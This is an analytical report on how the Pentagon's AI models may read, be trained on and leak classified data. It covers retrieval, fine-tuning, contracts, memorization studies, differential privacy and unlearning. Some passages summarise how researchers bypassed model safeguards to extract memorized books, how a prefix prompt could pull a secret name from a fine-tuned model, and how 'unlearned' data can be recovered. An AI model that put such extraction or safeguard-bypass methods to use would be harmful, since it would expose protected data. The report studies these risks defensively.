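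All of this rests on leaks. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the department had put off a review of the intelligence failure. In September, the department had still not released its internal investigation, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. One strike is also not enough to estimate an error rate for 13,000 targets. The department could estimate one by checking a random sample of the targets against current imagery, without publishing their locations.

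### Army units that cannot use the data

Accurate, connected data helps only if units can use it. In April the Army set up a task force, the Army Data Operations Center (ADOC), to help units manage their data. Its director, Colonel Reginald Evans, said it discovered "on really day one" that the Army also had a problem with access. Units around the world now send it tickets when they need data that sits on another network or behind a security boundary. Problems that took about two months to solve at the start now take days, according to *Army extends ADOC pilot by a year* (Harper, 2026).

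That supports Hegseth's diagnosis, since even these soldiers can't get at their own army's data. The improvement is less certain, because the claim comes from the center's deputy, Chad Nash, who compared the center with its own first weeks and did not give the number of tickets. Evans promised to "knock that boundary down" for soldiers who need data, but some security boundaries are there for good reason. Nash also said the small team depends on AI agents to handle the forms. That is fine for routine requests, but agents are a poor substitute for the person who knows why a boundary exists.

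Besides access, another problem is that many Army units aren't built to use more data, according to *The Army wants its units to use more data* (Myers, 2026). In an exercise described in War on the Rocks, many staff had never trained on the data tools and didn't want to start mid-exercise. One officer called the tools great but said, "I don't have time to figure out a new tool". The writer thought the officer was half right, and advised sending data teams first to units that already have some basic skill.

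The Army's chief data and analytics officer said in GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration* that the Army's speed has depended less on having the best algorithm than on how easily staff can fit AI agents into their existing work. Stanley told Congress that in Maven, good image-recognition models achieved little until engineers sat with users and rebuilt the way they worked. A catalog and a seven-day deadline for refusals do not provide that help.

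The Army has extended the center's pilot to October 1, 2027. Evans wants to make it permanent but still runs it with borrowed staff. Nash expects to use the extra year to measure how many requests come in and what blocks them. So far, people have argued from anecdotes about why soldiers lack data. If the Army published Nash's measurements, they would help settle the argument by showing how often an office refused to share the data, and how often the formats didn't match or nobody in the unit knew how to ask.

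## How AI models read the data and how they may be trained on it

An AI model can use the Pentagon's data in three ways. Someone can paste text into a prompt, software can look up documents when a question comes in (retrieval), or developers can train the model further on the documents (fine-tuning). The choice affects how many copies of the data exist, who outside the government can see them, and whether anyone can take them back.

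Suppose the Defense Intelligence Agency issues a two-page secret report that a foreign missile battery has moved from a port to a quarry. Five weeks later the agency learns that its source was mistaken and recalls the report.

### The report in a prompt, a library and a training set

An analyst on a secret network pastes the report into a chat window and asks what the move means for nearby ships. The software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends them to the server that runs the model. The model produces its answer one token at a time, using everything in the conversation so far. Answering doesn't change the model's weights. If the analyst asks a second question, the chat software sends the whole conversation again, because the model keeps nothing between requests. The report stays only in what the surrounding software saves, such as chat history, security logs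 and temporary caches that speed up the next answer.

Often the analyst doesn't know which of ten thousand reports to paste, and a model can take in only so much text at once. Retrieval automates the choice:

1. Software converts each report to plain text and cuts it into short passages.
2. A second model turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A database stores the lists alongside the passages.
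3. When the analyst asks about threats to shipping, the software turns the question into the same kind of list. It then finds the closest passages among those the analyst has permission to read.
4. The software adds those passages to the prompt, and the model answers as if the analyst had pasted them.

German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, compares this to briefing the model in a secure room. In the article's example, an analyst who works on Iraq can search only a library for that work, so a question about spies in China returns no results.

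For fine-tuning, developers put the report into a training set with thousands of others. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text and measures how much probability the model gave to the token that came next. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After many rounds, the developers save the adjusted weights as a new version of the model. The report is in the training set, which is an ordinary file, and it has slightly changed weights that all the other reports changed too.

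### Recalling the report

| | Prompt | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the report lasts | Until someone deletes the chats, logs and caches | Until someone removes it from the library and the logs | As long as anyone uses the new version |
| What a recall takes | Finding everyone who pasted it | Deleting one document and its passages | Retraining from the earlier version without it |
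| What the supplier can see | The prompts, if it runs the server or receives the logs | The retrieved passages, on the same condition | The training set, if its staff do the training, and the new weights, if it keeps a copy |

If the analyst has already written a briefing from the model's answer, someone has to correct that separately, whichever method the analyst used.

How much of the data a model's developer can see depends mainly on who runs the servers. German warns that text given to a commercial model could end up in later training, or in a cache that the provider can see. On an isolated government network, the developer would normally see none of the data unless its own cleared staff worked there or someone sent it records.

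Retrieval also involves other companies, some of which work more closely with the files than the famous AI labs do. Unstructured converts messy documents, including classified file formats, into searchable text. Arize AI tests and monitors retrieval systems. Ask Sage sells software that lets government staff ask commercial models questions about their own restricted data, and 14,000 government teams subscribed to it as of April. Much of the case for retrieval in German's article comes from people who sell it or used to sell it, but retrieval does have an advantage in a recall.

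Fine-tuning can be partly reversible because developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, which they can later detach. Detaching it removes the false report about the quarry, but also everything else the model learned through the adapter.

Fine-tuning is also a poor way to teach a model where one missile battery is. A model trained only once on a report of the location may fail to reproduce it, or may confuse the report with one on another battery. Retrieval therefore suits most questions about current facts. Fine-tuning works better for teaching skills, such as recognizing a launcher in a photograph or following a regional dialect. The best argument for training on secret data is that some skills require examples that exist only in secret files, such as recordings of a radar whose signals no civilian has picked up.

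### GenAI.mil and its users

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that officials said Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow. In January, Hegseth promised that Grok would arrive that month. OpenAI announced its plans in February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and by June it expected ChatGPT to arrive in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). Grok and ChatGPT both appeared on August 31. A dispute over contract terms kept Claude off the portal.

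*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT arrived after "months of security testing". This is mildly reassuring, since the models came months late even though Hegseth had publicly promised Grok at its owner's site. But it isn't clear how much of the delay came from testing and how much from contracts or engineering.

Vincent reported that all three models are approved for IL5, so the portal's limit has not changed since January. Staff may therefore use the portal for a sensitive but unclassified maintenance schedule, but not for the report on the missile battery.

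GenAI.mil mostly supports the simpler ways of using data. The military ChatGPT offers chat, file uploads, shared projects and custom chatbots, so a team can ask questions about documents it has uploaded. In April, German reported that the portal could not search secure databases held elsewhere. In September, an unnamed official complained that other software still could not send the portal requests. The official also claimed to get as much done in 20 minutes at home, with a paid Claude subscription, as in four hours on government systems (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), but this is only one person's estimate. Opening databases under Hegseth's order does little for the portal's users if they still have to download files and upload them by hand.

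Use of generative AI in the department has grown quickly. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said on September 22 that 1.7 million of the department's three million people had used the GenAI.mil portal (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). About half a million of them seemed to use it nearly every day. Mazol said roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began.

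Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more users in a week than Mazol had counted in total, so the two figures can't both be right. Mazol's was probably out of date, because *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same total in early July. By either Mazol's or Graham's figure, more than half the department has tried the portal.

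The counts of AI agents are less reliable. On May 1 the department said its staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" in five months. Two weeks later Stanley told Congress that the portal's Agent Factory had deployed over 60,000. Perhaps the larger figure includes agents that people created and then abandoned. The official who complained to Vincent in September could not build agents, so the word "agent" may also cover anything from a chatbot with saved instructions to software that carries out tasks by itself.

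None of these numbers measure what data people put into the portal. A clerk who asks for help with an email counts the same as an engineer who uploads a fleet's repair records.

### The May 2026 agreements for classified networks

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists the companies as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection, SpaceX and Oracle, which was added a few hours after the rest. SpaceX now includes xAI, which makes Grok. The approval covers IL6 systems, which handle secret data, and the higher-level systems known as IL7.

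Of the eight companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly supply the clouds that store the data, while OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply models that process it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, described open-source models as a new effort for the department. With an open model, the department can copy the weights onto its own servers and run them without connecting to the developer. That would be the best arrangement for secret files, provided the model is good enough.

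In its announcement, the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it would pay. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts and others were still working out the details. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth to provide the full terms by July 20 and to say whether they were the same for all eight companies. She also asked why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public.

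The best account of which models are in use on these networks comes from Michael, who told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' models, and that the rest would move by the end of the month. He said all the work in the Maven Smart System had moved months earlier, and its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. He named no other replacement in use there, though Google's models have been approved since May.

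Michael said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. But he was then in a court fight with Anthropic and offered no test results, so this is weak evidence of which model reads military data best.

GenAI.mil was still an unclassified service in late September. Mazol said the department was "going to" extend frontier models to the secret and top secret networks and to special access programs. So an analyst with Maven can already use a commercial model on some classified data, but one with only GenAI.mil can't.

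### The plan to train on classified data

On March 17, 2026, MIT Technology Review reported, citing an unnamed US defense official, that the Pentagon was discussing whether to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models could read classified data but not be trained on it, according to The Decoder.

Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* gives the main safeguards. The training would happen in a secure data center approved to host classified projects. The department would use a copy of a company's model and would remain the only owner of the data. In rare cases, a company employee with the right clearance might see the data. The Decoder adds that the department planned to first test how well the models performed with unclassified data.

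That first test is a good idea because it could show whether training improves a model's answers enough to justify the effort. Developers could fine-tune one copy of a model on commercial satellite pictures, give another copy the same pictures through retrieval, and compare their answers. If the trained copy did no better, the department would have little reason to train models on secret files. A better result would show that training helps, but not whether a model would repeat secrets to users who lack clearance for them, since the pictures are unclassified.

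The department has been promised ownership of the data, but the press accounts don't say who would own or store the new weights, which are what is valuable and dangerous after training. The department would presumably have to classify weights that could reveal secret information, which would keep them inside approved facilities. A contract should still specify who controls the weights, who may copy them, and what happens to them when the contract ends.

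No one seems to have announced that the training has begun. The clearest later step came in May, when Stanley, the head of the CDAO, testified publicly about the idea, which an anonymous official had described earlier. In July, CoreWeave and Leidos announced plans for an AI cloud in data centers accredited for highly sensitive intelligence (Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). That cloud could host this kind of training, but no public information connects it to the Pentagon's plan.

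The department has also shown interest in custom models for reasons other than secret data. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract text that sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the text was a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording. A government lawyer had first confirmed the text as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. A developer could make such a model by fine-tuning on invented examples, without using any military files.

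### The AI Arsenal

Training on classified data at scale requires computers that can hold it. The national and regional centers in Stanley's May testimony belong to a planned network called the AI Arsenal, which also includes portable units.

| Tier | Power | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National centers | 100 megawatts or more each | Train the largest models on "national scale classified datasets" |
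| Regional centers | 10 megawatts or more each | Fine-tune models for one part of the world and serve commands and intelligence agencies there |
| Portable units | Up to 1 megawatt each | Analyze drone video and intercepted signals near the fighting, even without a connection |

An AI chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws very roughly two kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would run about 50,000 chips. That is ample for fine-tuning but small for training a leading model from scratch, since AI companies are now planning sites of a gigawatt or more. Unless the national centers are much larger than the stated minimum, they will probably be more useful for adapting companies' models than for replacing them.

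Stanley did not define "national scale". It could mean data pooled from several agencies, which would be the most useful for finding patterns and the hardest to reconcile with need-to-know rules.

The portable units would make recalls harder. A unit on a ship with no connection would still have the report about the quarry in its library after every office ashore had deleted it. The unit could at least tell users when it last received corrections. OpenAI's models may not be available for these units, because the company's *Our agreement with the Department of War* limits deployment under the agreement to the cloud and excludes "the edge", meaning equipment in the field.

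It is unclear how much of the Arsenal exists. Stanley said the department was building national centers on federal land, beside power plants that the military services plan for their bases, and would use companies' existing computers in the meantime. In the testimony, Stanley gave no budget or specific site and promised Congress more details later. Stanley also said the department had 640 million acres, but that is roughly the area of all federal land, most of which is managed by other agencies. There seems to be no public record of a finished national center or of money set aside for one.

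The department is short of computing power for the models it already uses. "We don't have the capacity," Stanley said in September, adding that the whole industry had the same problem. Stanley wanted smaller models suited to each task. A large training run would compete for the same chips, unless the new centers open first.

### What suppliers may keep or learn

In July 2025, the CDAO awarded the original contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million each (CDAO (2025)). Most of what the public knows about the contracts' terms comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit.

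Under these contracts, the companies may receive test datasets for military uses, along with briefings on operations and threats. The department hoped the exchange would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. Military data can therefore influence a company's models even if no one trains on it. For example, if a company found through a military test that its model misreads supply abbreviations, its engineers could fix the problem in the next commercial version using examples they wrote themselves. That would usually be harmless, but a test built from secret files can reveal what the military considers important or finds difficult.

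The contract language that The Intercept quotes does not settle how long a company may keep prompts or test data, or whether it may train its commercial models on them. The answer could be in the redacted parts. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of a February 27 amendment to OpenAI's contract. The released documents for Google and xAI have no such section, but this proves little because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

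In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from training public or commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent. The rule exempts national security systems, so it doesn't cover the classified networks. Even where it applies, it doesn't specify how long suppliers may keep logs or who may read them.

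OpenAI has said more than most suppliers about its access. The same February amendment lets its engineers work inside combatant commands to help staff use its models. The company also says it runs its own "safety stack" on the classified deployment and keeps cleared employees "in the loop". These are sensible ways to enforce limits on use, but they require some access to the data. A filter has to process a prompt to detect a forbidden request, and an employee has to see at least part of the request to investigate it. The files would be safest if the supplier saw none of them, but it would then have to trust the department to respect the contract. OpenAI does not say how much of a classified conversation its employees can read.

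Warren asked Hegseth detailed questions about surveillance, autonomous weapons and testing, but she did not ask specifically whether suppliers may keep the data or learn from it. The full contracts she requested should make that clear, if Congress receives them.

The department also has a commercial reason to be careful about training. Michael wants several suppliers because the best model changes "every month". The department can switch the model that uses a retrieval library with fairly little work, since the new model only has to read the documents already there. Fine-tuned weights work only with the model they were made for, so each time the department changed suppliers, it would have to expose its secret files to another round of training.

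## How a model can reveal data to the wrong user

The Pentagon's plan to train AI models on classified data became public in March 2026. According to Engadget's summary, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued at the time that if the whole department shared one model, staff could get information from it that they have no clearance to see. Mehta, who had led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, was not worried that the secrets would become public, since the trained models would be for military use only.

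Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs the software company Unstructured, described the same problem to German. If every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, Raymond said, "compartmentalization goes out the window". Raymond has a commercial interest in retrieval, but his technical point is sound.

### One name and three users

Suppose a harbor pilot in a foreign port secretly tells the Defense Intelligence Agency that a ship has unloaded missiles. The agency records this in three documents. A secret summary says that missiles have arrived, and a top secret report adds that a source with access to the port saw them. A file in a separate compartment gives the pilot's name.

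Three people then ask an AI assistant who saw the missiles.

| User | Documents the model receives through retrieval | Documents a model fine-tuned on all three can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics planner with a Secret clearance | The summary | All three |
| Analyst with a Top Secret clearance | The summary and the report | All three |
| The pilot's handler, with a Top Secret clearance and access to the compartment | All three | All three |

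With retrieval, the software checks each document's label against the user's access rights before it gives the model anything. If an analyst isn't allowed to see a file, the model doesn't receive it when answering that analyst, so no wording of the question can make the model repeat it.

After fine-tuning, the software has no labels to check. Each document slightly shifts many of the model's billions of weights, so no particular group of weights holds the pilot's file and could carry its label. Current models also lack built-in mechanisms for fine-grained permissions, according to *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). A developer could tell the model in the prompt that the analyst may not see the name, but the model might not follow that instruction.

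The model could also identify the pilot without using the name. In a 2025 Microsoft paper, *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned model can paraphrase restricted material it has not memorized word for word. If the model told the analyst that the source boards incoming ships, that might narrow the search to a dozen people.

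### What a closed network prevents

A closed network greatly reduces the chance that a secret reaches the public. Outsiders can't send the model questions, and the department knows who its users are, can log what they ask and can prosecute them. Mehta already accounts for this.

Separate networks also help keep classification levels apart. The department would presumably treat a model trained on the pilot's file as top secret and keep it off the secret network, where the planner works. Vincent reported in September that the department's AI workspaces already have different suppliers and security levels, so the department does not yet have a single model for everyone.

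But the analyst and the handler use the same network, so isolating that network does not protect the compartment. Mehta's objection is therefore stronger for compartments and need-to-know than for classification levels.

### Retrieval needs accurate labels

Retrieval can also fail because many of the Pentagon's labels are wrong. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an October memo in which Deputy Secretary Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for "incorrect classifications". An Air Force notice in August described high error rates and frequent over-classification. The software will show the pilot's file to the analyst if someone labels it too low, and too high a label on the summary will keep the planner from learning that the missiles exist.

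Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information. The trial is to begin within six months. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce human labeling errors but could also misclassify information faster. The department can at least correct a label in a library, and retrieval will use the new label starting with the next question.

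The software also has to account for who will read the answer. If the handler asks the assistant to draft a message to the analyst, checking only the handler's access rights would let the name reach the analyst. Bhatt and colleagues argue that the software should use only material that everyone involved is allowed to see.

### How researchers measure memorization

A model has memorized a passage if training has made it assign that exact wording a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to produce the passage. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test, in which researchers take 100 tokens of known training text and prompt the model with the first 50. Extraction succeeds only if the model produces the other 50 exactly.

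This test can miss a lot of memorized text, because one changed word counts as a failure and a model that fails once may succeed on the tenth attempt. It can also give false positives, because a capable model can guess predictable text or copy it from the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends running the same test on similar text that the model was never trained on.

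*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that some earlier estimates put the memorized share of training sequences between 0.1% and 10%. These are averages for particular models and datasets, so they can't show whether a given model has memorized the pilot's name.

### What recent studies found

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. When asked to continue the first Harry Potter novel, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of it almost word for word. The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of the other two models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then produced 96% of the book, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 4% before refusing to continue. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

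All four companies now have newer models. The study still shows that a model can store a whole book and that safeguards don't reliably stop the model from reproducing it. But a famous novel probably appears many times in a model's training data, much more often than a secret report would.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) measures how much repetition in training data affects the recovery of email addresses from models, using the public archive of emails from the energy company Enron, which was in the models' training data. Researchers recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once, or about 1 in 600, and 1,191 of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times, or more than 1 in 4. Addresses in email signatures are especially exposed because every message and quoted reply repeats them.

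Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) ran the public experiment closest to the Pentagon's plan, described in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four small models on about 75,000 training examples plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each of which appeared between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before an address or number and asked for what came next.

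| Model | Once | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 16% | 64% | 95% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1% | 47% | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 62% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 46% |

The table gives the share of details the models revealed after ordinary fine-tuning with the same main settings. Noor and colleagues separately tested each model with the settings that gave it the best scores on its tasks. The four models then revealed between 69% and 96% of the details that appeared ten times. Gemma 3 revealed 30% of those that appeared only once, although this varied widely between runs. These results are discouraging because a military developer would also choose settings for performance.

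Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) got a different result with hospital records. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, they trained models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German discharge summaries, then tried to recover patients' names. Given the text before each name, none of the seven fine-tuned models completed more than 40 occurrences correctly. The model that completed 40 had completed 51 before fine-tuning, so at least some of these successes were guesses. How often a name was repeated explained less than a quarter of the variation in which names the models revealed.

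The models in the two experiments learned different tasks. Noor and colleagues trained models to supply private details and then tested them with the same kind of request, a setup that makes leakage more likely. In the hospital study, the models read records that contained names but learned to write plans that did not call for them. A model trained to write complete intelligence reports is therefore probably riskier than one trained to label them by topic.

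### Would classified training leak more?

No public study has tested a model fine-tuned on classified data. The most worrying difference between classified data and the data already tested is repetition. A classified collection may contain only a few thousand documents, many of them about the same ship or source, and developers may train a model on a small collection several times. Noor and colleagues went through their data three times, so a detail that appeared ten times in the data came up about thirty times during training.

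A cleared user would also be unusually well placed to write a prompt that extracts a secret. Both fine-tuning studies assumed that the person asking knows the words just before the secret. An outsider seldom does, but the analyst may have a version of a report with only the pilot's name removed. Pasting in the sentence up to the gap would closely reproduce the researchers' test, and an analyst could do this by accident while asking for a summary.

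The Pentagon would probably fine-tune much larger models. Bhatt and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models memorized more, though in the hospital study fine-tuning did not consistently increase leakage from the larger models.

Many military uses, however, don't require names. Storing a source's identity would do little to help a model recognize a launcher in photographs, and the hospital results suggest that models often don't reveal details irrelevant to their task. But even a low rate of exposure can be serious. At 1 in 600, a model trained on data containing 10,000 sources' names would expose about 17 of them.

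The department could measure the risk before it uses any classified data. It plans to test models on unclassified data first, and developers could plant invented names in that data, some once and some fifty times. People without access to the data could then try to get the names out of the model.

### Separate models

The safest way to share a fine-tuned model is to give it only to people who may read everything in its training data. Bhatt and colleagues propose this rule, and Microsoft has built an early version into a product for companies. Under this rule, the analyst would not get a model trained on the pilot's file. If a model revealed its training data, its users would see only what they were already allowed to read.

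The rule is expensive, though, because in the worst case the department would need a version for every combination of compartments, and ten compartments can combine in 1,024 ways. It could make fewer versions by training each on less data, but a version for everyone could use only documents that everyone may read. In German's article, Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, called the general problem a "Catch-22" because a model fed enough data "knows too much."

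A cheaper design uses one base model with a detachable adapter for each compartment. The software attaches only the adapters the user is authorized to use. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes two such systems, AdapterSwap and FlexOlmo, but warns that modular designs make models harder to distribute and run. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) proposes adapters that give full answers to requests with the right digital key and hide personal details in answers to other requests. The safest version would keep the pilot's name out of the base model and out of every adapter the analyst can use. If the name is in shared weights and an adapter only teaches the model to hide it, a clever prompt might still reveal it.

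One of the main reasons to train a model on data from all compartments is to let it connect facts across them, and separate adapters also make that harder.

### Removing names and filtering answers

Developers should delete the pilot's name before training, which is easy, but other details, such as a night shift at one pier, may still identify the pilot. In many military documents, the secret is a plan or a weakness, and if someone removes it, the model can't learn about it. Bhatt and colleagues add that removing details gives no formal guarantee.

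An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. It can catch names on a list, but a list of every secret source would itself be dangerous to keep. The filter may miss a misspelled name or a description of the pilot's job. It also can't determine whether the answer came from a document the user is allowed to read.

Even imperfect safeguards may slow a leaker down. Ahmed and colleagues needed 5,179 attempts to make GPT-4.1 start reproducing the novel. On a logged network, someone should notice an analyst who asks for the same source's name that many times.

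### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. The usual method calculates how each training example would change the weights and shrinks any change above a set limit. It then adds random noise to the combined change. The guarantee is:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Here *M* is the training procedure, *D* and *D′* are datasets that differ in one record, and *S* is any set of possible trained models. Under the formula, training must lead to nearly the same range of results with or without that record. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how far the probabilities may differ, and a smaller value gives more privacy. The parameter δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, roughly the chance that the ε limit fails.

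Google trained its small model VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion, according to *VaultGemma* (2025). An ε of 2 means that including a record in the training data can make any result at most 7.4 times as likely, apart from a small allowance set by δ. Google's researchers tested the model on about a million samples of its training text and detected no memorization.

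Private training made VaultGemma less accurate. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it answered 11% of the questions correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of similar size. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, it scored 52%, compared with 71% for Gemma 3 1B. Part of the gap comes from Gemma 3's newer design. *VaultGemma* puts today's private training about five years behind ordinary training.

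The large loss on factual questions is to be expected, because differential privacy limits the effect of any one record and so makes rare facts hard to learn. Intelligence files consist largely of rare facts. Differential privacy is therefore better suited to a model that learns a skill from many examples than to one that must retain details from a single report.

Differential privacy also protects only the data that developers train with it. After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma revealed 46% of the details that appeared fifty times in the fine-tuning data. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the four models with differential privacy at an ε of 5, they extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts. They also tried shrinking the changes that training makes to the model without adding noise, but this was less reliable and made Gemma 3 leak more of the details that appeared fifty times.

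The accuracy losses in that experiment varied a lot. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score about 33%, Gemma 2 fell from 87% to 74% and Llama 3.2 fell from 79% to 47%. With better settings, Gemma 2 lost only eight points. Szep and colleagues also found that differential privacy could sharply reduce leakage, but training with it was unstable.

Repetition also weakens the guarantee. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens and treats a repeated sequence as a separate record. If the pilot's name appeared in ten sequences, the ε protecting it would rise from 2 to 20, and the permitted ratio from 7.4 to about 485 million. Attacks often achieve far less than the formula allows, as the 9,600 failures suggest, but a guarantee this weak would not be meaningful to an agency protecting a source's life.

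### Deleting a report from a trained model

Retraining a fine-tuned model without a recalled report is the only certain way to remove the report's influence. *Delete and Retain* (2025) calls this simple in principle but often impractical for models in use, because retraining takes a lot of computing and new deletions keep arriving. Retraining one adapter takes much less computing than retraining a whole model, but doing it for every recalled report would still be a burden.

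Researchers have therefore developed "unlearning" methods that adjust an existing model to suppress chosen information. These methods may hide the information instead of erasing it. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on a model trained on invented details of 400 people, using the methods to make it forget some of those details. After one method, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but the researchers recovered up to 97% of the forgotten postcodes by choosing the *least* likely letter or digit at each step. This worked because the method had pushed the right answers to the bottom of the model's rankings.

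An ordinary chat user can't see those rankings, so unlearning may be good enough against casual questions. It is much weaker against an administrator or a thief who has the weights.

Forgotten material can also return when engineers compress a model to run on smaller computers. Khan and Sohel (2026) found in *DurableUn* that strong compression restored some of this material in models that had passed their tests. Compression recovered little in the postcode study, so the danger seems to depend on the data and the method. The Pentagon would have reason to retest a model after compressing it and before putting it on one of its planned portable units.

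These limits matter whenever a document's classification changes. If an official moves a report from Secret to Top Secret, a library only has to relabel it. But a Secret-level model trained on the report may then hold Top Secret information, and the department would have to withdraw or retrain it. The trial of automated classification could make this problem more common, since software may correct thousands of labels at once.

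The same problem arises if an ally withdraws permission to use its reports. The department could promptly delete them from its libraries, but it could not honestly promise that a model trained on them retained nothing from them. It could prepare by training a separate adapter on each ally's data, so that it could remove one without affecting the others. It would also need a record of which documents were used to train each model version. The published accounts of the training plan don't mention such a record.

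## How pooled data can be stolen, inferred or corrupted

Extracting secrets from a model's weights is one of the harder ways to steal military data. Most of the other ways are older than AI, but thieves can steal more with them when one platform holds data from hundreds of systems.

### Secrets that nobody wrote down

An enemy can sometimes work out a secret from individually harmless records. In a hypothetical case, a fighter squadron will leave for the Middle East on April 14. The date is secret, but three unclassified systems contain traces of the preparations.

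| Record | What it shows | Innocent explanation | Departure dates it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel orders | Three times the usual jet fuel, due April 10 | A training exercise | April 10 or later |
| Leave records | Everyone back by April 13, and no leave after that | An inspection | April 13 or later |
| Flight schedule | Visiting jets take over the squadron's parking spaces on April 15 | Repairs to another runway | April 14 or earlier |

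The leave records and the flight schedule together narrow the possibilities to two days. The fuel order suggests that the jets are going a long way.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the innocent explanations stop being believable. Assume that the squadron deploys in one month out of 20 and that a deployment always produces all three patterns. Assume also that each pattern turns up by chance in one ordinary month out of ten. For someone who has seen *n* of the patterns, the probability of a deployment is:

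$$P=\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.1^{\,n}}$$

One pattern gives about 34%, two give 84% and three give 98%. The 98% figure is too high in practice, because a large exercise could produce all three patterns at once.

The fitness app Strava published a world map of its users' exercise routes without their names. In January 2018, Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that it showed the outlines of military bases in places like Syria, where few local people used the app. Routes that weren't secret individually revealed the bases when combined. That August the Pentagon banned troops from using location-tracking features in operational areas.

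The rule that lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items covers such cases. Under the Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), a compilation of secret items can likewise become top secret. A senior official must make that decision and record it in the program's classification guide, which tells others how to mark documents. The official should not classify a collection merely because it is large, and must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. A table that lists the squadron's fuel, leave and flights side by side could therefore be secret, while a server with a million unrelated fuel orders would not be.

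Officials have not always drawn the line there. The Navy once told them to consider the rule because of "the large volume of data" on its networks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is close to the reasoning the 2025 manual discourages. Specialists disagree about whether a compilation of unclassified facts should always stay unclassified, according to a handbook chapter on the Federation of American Scientists website.

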